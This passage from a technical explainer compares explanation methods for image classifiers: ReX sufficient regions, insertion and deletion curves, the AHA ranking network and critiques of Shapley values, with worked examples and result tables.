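5. Add pixels from the top of the ranking until the original class returns.

The process takes about six seconds per image. Chockler and colleagues also applied step 5 to the rankings from other methods, so the sizes are comparable. These are the average sizes on ImageNet, as a percentage of the image.

| Ranking | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
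|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 3.4 | 62.8 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 4.9 | 22.5 |
| RISE | 10.3 | 6.2 | 33.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9 | 43.6 | 54.8 |

They summarise ReX's regions as 3% to 5% of the image, but this fits only the two convolutional networks. The transformer's regions averaged 14% to 22% across the four datasets. They also suggest that KernelSHAP is a poor fit for images, but they ran every method with its default settings. KernelSHAP has to run the classifier a very large number of times per image to be accurate, so its ranking here may be mostly noise.

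The regions from DeepCover and ReX are always sufficient with the filler used, because both programs stop only when the classifier returns the original class. These regions may not be the smallest, or even subset-minimal. Suppose a photograph shows two seals, and the classifier needs the eyes and nose of either one. All four patches have a responsibility of 1/2. If the ranking happens to start with the first seal's eyes, then the second seal's eyes, then the first seal's nose, the program stops with three patches, although the second seal's eyes are unnecessary.

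Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a pixel added early can become unnecessary later, but they expect few such pixels. Chockler and colleagues call their regions very close to minimal, but compare them only with regions from other methods, not with known smallest ones. A sensible final step would be to try removing each pixel from the region in turn. For a region covering 3.3% of a standard photograph, one pass would take about 1,700 runs of the classifier.

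### From regions to a ranking

One way to turn regions into a ranking is to find the best mask at several areas and add the masks up. A pixel that appears even in the smallest masks then gets a high total. When each mask contains all the smaller ones, the totals recover the ranking. In the independent example above, the best sets are A, then A with B, then all three, so the totals are 3, 2 and 1. In the original three-patch example, the best sets are A, then B with C, then all three. Each patch appears twice, so the totals are equal and give no order.

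Another way to get a ranking from sufficient sets is to count how often each feature appears in them. Amoukou and Brunel propose this in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, using either all subset-minimal sets or only the smallest ones. A feature with a frequency of 1 is in every set, so the prediction depends on it. At a threshold of 0.5, the subset-minimal sets are A alone and B with C, so all three patches have a frequency of 1/2, even though only A is sufficient alone. Counting only the smallest set gives A a frequency of 1 and the others 0, which hides the fact that B and C are sufficient together. ReX's responsibility is a reasonable compromise, because it gives B and C some credit, but less than it gives A.

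Amoukou and Brunel compared their frequencies with SHAP on synthetic data with 100 features. The target is X₁ + X₂ when X₅ ≤ 0 and X₃ + X₄ when X₅ > 0, and the other 95 features are noise. They report these averages for 1,000 cases where X₅ was positive, ignoring the signs of the SHAP values.

| Feature | Frequency in sufficient sets | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 1.47 |
| X₂ | 0 | 1.54 |
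| X₃ | 1 | 0.56 |
| X₄ | 1 | 0.56 |
| X₅ | 1 | 0.86 |

They conclude that SHAP ranks the two unused features above the ones that matter. But the published SHAP values for X₁ and X₂ are probably swapped with those for X₃ and X₄. If we treat the features as independent, the exact Shapley value of X₁ is a quarter of the feature's value, and that of X₃ is three quarters. With the spread of values in their data, the averages should be about 0.48 for X₁ and X₂, 1.44 for X₃ and X₄, and 0.89 for X₅. These are close to the published figures if the two pairs are swapped back.

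Another of their results supports this. When they took the top three features for each case, SHAP found 73% of the relevant ones, which it could hardly have done if it usually ranked X₁ and X₂ first. The sufficient sets found 99%. SHAP gives X₁ some credit because it also counts what X₁ adds before X₅ is known, when the model might still use X₁.

### Insertion and deletion curves

People often judge a ranking by how the predicted probability changes along it. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two curves for this with RISE. The insertion curve starts with a blank or blurred image and adds pixels from the top of the ranking. The deletion curve starts with the whole image and removes them in the same order. With T_k for the top k of N pixels, the scores are the average heights of the curves:

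$$\text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} u(T_k), \qquad \text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} u(\text{all pixels except } T_k)$$

A good ranking should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score. The three patches can be ranked in six orders, but B and C are interchangeable, so there are only three distinct results.

| Order | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | Patches needed to reach 0.9 |
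|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.743 | 0.367 | 0.377 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0.677 | 0.433 | 0.243 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0.577 | 0.267 | 0.310 | 3 |

The order A, B, C has the best insertion score because its first patch raises the probability to 0.60. But B, C, A reaches 0.9 sooner, so it is better for finding a sufficient region at that threshold. The third order has the best deletion score, since removing B and then A reduces the probability to almost nothing. No single order is best on all three measures, and an average over the whole curve is a poor guide to where the curve crosses a particular threshold.

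Chockler and colleagues argue that the deletion curve does not reliably measure a ranking's quality. They divide each curve by the classifier's confidence on the whole image. For a photograph of starfish, the ReX ranking scored 0.97 on insertion but a poor 0.32 on deletion, where lower is better. The ranking had four separate peaks, and each gave a sufficient region, so the probability stayed high until most of the peaks had been deleted. The ranking for a photograph of a bison had only one peak and scored 0.10 on deletion.

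This is a good reason not to compare deletion scores between photographs, but a weaker reason to ignore them when comparing rankings of the same photograph, since the backups are the same for every ranking. The argument also favors ReX, which had a worse deletion score on ImageNet with ResNet50 than GradientSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values from gradients (0.34 against 0.10). ReX did better on insertion, scoring 1.11 to GradientSHAP's 0.65. GradientSHAP's low deletion score may be partly because removing scattered pixels makes the image look unnatural, so neither result shows which ranking is better.

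### Training a network on the curves

If these curves are the test, a network can be trained directly to do well on them. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to score every pixel of a photograph for a given class. The training loss is the deletion score minus the insertion score, plus a penalty on isolated peaks.

The curves depend only on the order of the scores. A small change to one score usually leaves the order alone, so the derivative is zero, and when the order changes, the curves jump. The method, called AHA, therefore replaces sorting with a soft version.

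1. Average the scores over the cells of a grid, which has between 7 and 28 cells per side. Vary the size and position of the grid at random, so that the network doesn't learn to exploit one grid.
2. Set up a list of N evenly spaced target values from 1 down to 1/N, one for each place in the ranking. Compare every score with every target. The closer they are, the better the cell fits that place.
3. Add random noise, divide by a temperature, and turn the results into positive weights. Rescale the rows and columns of this table repeatedly until each sums to 1. Every cell now has a share of every place.
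4. Add up each cell's shares of the first k places. The result is a soft mask for the top k cells.
5. Use 16 such masks to approximate the two curves, and adjust the network by gradient descent.

With two cells and no noise, the first cell's share of first place is σ((a₁ − a₂)/2τ), where a₁ and a₂ are the cells' scores, τ is the temperature and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.6 and the temperature is 0.1, the first cell gets 73% of first place and the second gets 27%. Raising the first cell's score slightly also raises its share slightly, so the share has a usable derivative, which ordinary sorting lacks.

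After training, the network scores each photograph in a single pass. A few more steps of gradient descent on that photograph can refine the scores. Schinagl and colleagues tested the network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, averaging over black, grey and blurred fillers. The average drop is the confidence lost when the image is multiplied by the heatmap, so lower is better.

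| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop (%) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 0.547 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 | 13.645 |
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 20.4 | 0.006 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3 | 0.014 |

TIS leaves sets of patches out of the transformer, and MDA searches for the best order separately for each image. Without refinement, AHA takes about a thousandth as long as MDA, matches it on insertion and beats it on deletion, but does worse than TIS on insertion. With three refinement steps, AHA is best on both insertion and deletion and takes half as long as TIS.

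These results are less surprising than they look, because AHA trains on the same two measures it is scored on. TIS remains better on the average drop, which AHA did not train on, although refined AHA was the best on this measure with a second transformer, ViT-B/32. The network also needs retraining for every new classifier.

Even perfect training wouldn't make the ranking suitable for finding every sufficient region. AHA gives the two curves equal weight, and in the three-patch example the order A, B, C gives the largest difference between them. Adding patches in that order until they reach a threshold of 0.9 selects the whole image.

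### Can Shapley values put irrelevant features first?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, raise a more basic objection to rankings, which is that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature first. They use the strict definition of sufficiency, under which the prediction must stay the same whatever values the other features take. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In their example, a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, the only subset-minimal sufficient set consists of features 2, 3 and 4. Feature 1 is therefore irrelevant, but it has the largest absolute Shapley value.

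A simpler made-up rule shows how this can happen. A classifier predicts an infection if a person is unvaccinated and has at least one of three symptoms. For an unvaccinated person with no symptoms, it predicts no infection. The lack of symptoms alone guarantees that prediction, so vaccination is irrelevant. If we replace unknown features with "yes" or "no" at random, the Shapley values for predicting an infection are as follows:

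| Feature | Shapley value | In a subset-minimal sufficient set? |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated | +0.266 | no |
| First symptom absent | −0.234 | yes |
| Second symptom absent | −0.234 | yes |
| Third symptom absent | −0.234 | yes |

Vaccination gets a large value because it affects the prediction while the symptoms are unknown. In that case, learning that the person is unvaccinated doubles the chance of a positive prediction, from 0.44 to 0.88. Once we know that all three symptoms are absent, vaccination status has no effect on the prediction.

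The signs of the feature scores weaken the objection in this case. Being unvaccinated counts towards an infection, but the classifier predicted no infection. If we rank the features by how much they support the prediction, vaccination comes last. The mistake is to rank by size alone and read the top feature as the reason for the prediction.

Signs can't explain every case, however. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives examples in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of 0, and in some of them an irrelevant feature has a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of variables, there are yes-or-no functions in which irrelevant features outrank relevant ones. The proof doesn't establish how often such functions occur among trained classifiers, and the paper leaves their distribution to later research.

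The critics have since made a narrower claim. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that the fault lies in the function whose changes the Shapley values divide up, not in the Shapley values themselves. *The Explanation Game* (2025), a follow-up to Marques-Silva and Huang's work, agrees and proposes a replacement that avoids the reported problems.

Changing the function can help, for example by making it 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. Adding an irrelevant feature can never change the function from 0 to 1, since the feature would then belong to a subset-minimal sufficient set. Its Shapley value is therefore always 0. In the infection example, vaccination gets 0 and each absent symptom gets 1/3. However, these values explain only what guarantees the decision, so they leave out the fact that being unvaccinated raises the risk.

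Watson and colleagues had already interpreted the usual scores in a way that makes them correct. They treat the average output for a set of known features as a measure of how sufficient that set is. A feature's Shapley value is then the average sufficiency it adds to a random set of other features. Vaccination adds something to most incomplete sets, so its score is correct, but the score doesn't measure whether the prediction needs that feature. They still prefer to report the sufficient sets directly, because people find it hard to turn Shapley values into a statement about what the model does.

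The examples are a strong reason not to use the usual Shapley values to decide which features a prediction depends on, but they don't show that the values fail to measure average effects. They also apply poorly to photographs, because no small region of a photograph is likely to guarantee a prediction against every replacement of the other pixels. Chockler and colleagues reject this strict definition of sufficiency for images because they find its results much less intuitive.

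### Sufficiency and necessity in one objective

Bharti and colleagues, in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, try to connect regions and Shapley values by searching for one set that is both sufficient and necessary. "Necessary" has their strict meaning here, so removing the set must bring the output close to its value when every feature is missing. For sets of at most a chosen size, they minimise

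$$\alpha\,\big|u(\text{all}) - u(S)\big| + (1-\alpha)\,\big|u(\text{rest}) - u(\varnothing)\big|$$

where α sets the balance between the two. This is similar to Dabkowski and Gal's objective, but it limits the size directly instead of penalising it. With equal weights, the three patches give these results.

| Set | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
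| B | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| A, B | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| B, C | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

The best single patch is A and the best pair is A with B or C, so a ranking that starts with A contains both. But when α is above 0.625, the best pair is B and C while the best single patch is still A, so again no ranking contains both.

They also prove a link to Shapley values in a two-player game, where one player is the chosen set of features and the other is everything outside it. A set with a low value of the joint objective must have a high Shapley value in this game. Because the whole set is one player, the result does not rank the features within it.

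In their image experiments, the choice between sufficiency and necessity changed the region considerably. For a smile classifier, the mouth alone was sufficient, but the necessary region also included the dimples and eyes. In brain scans with several haemorrhages, the sufficient regions covered only one or two of them, while the necessary regions covered at least part of every one. The regions from the joint objective were almost the same as the necessary ones.

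However, the classifier gave even an average scan a probability of about 0.64 for a haemorrhage, so removing a necessary region lowered the output only to about that level. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would still label the scan as showing a haemorrhage after all the evidence had been removed.
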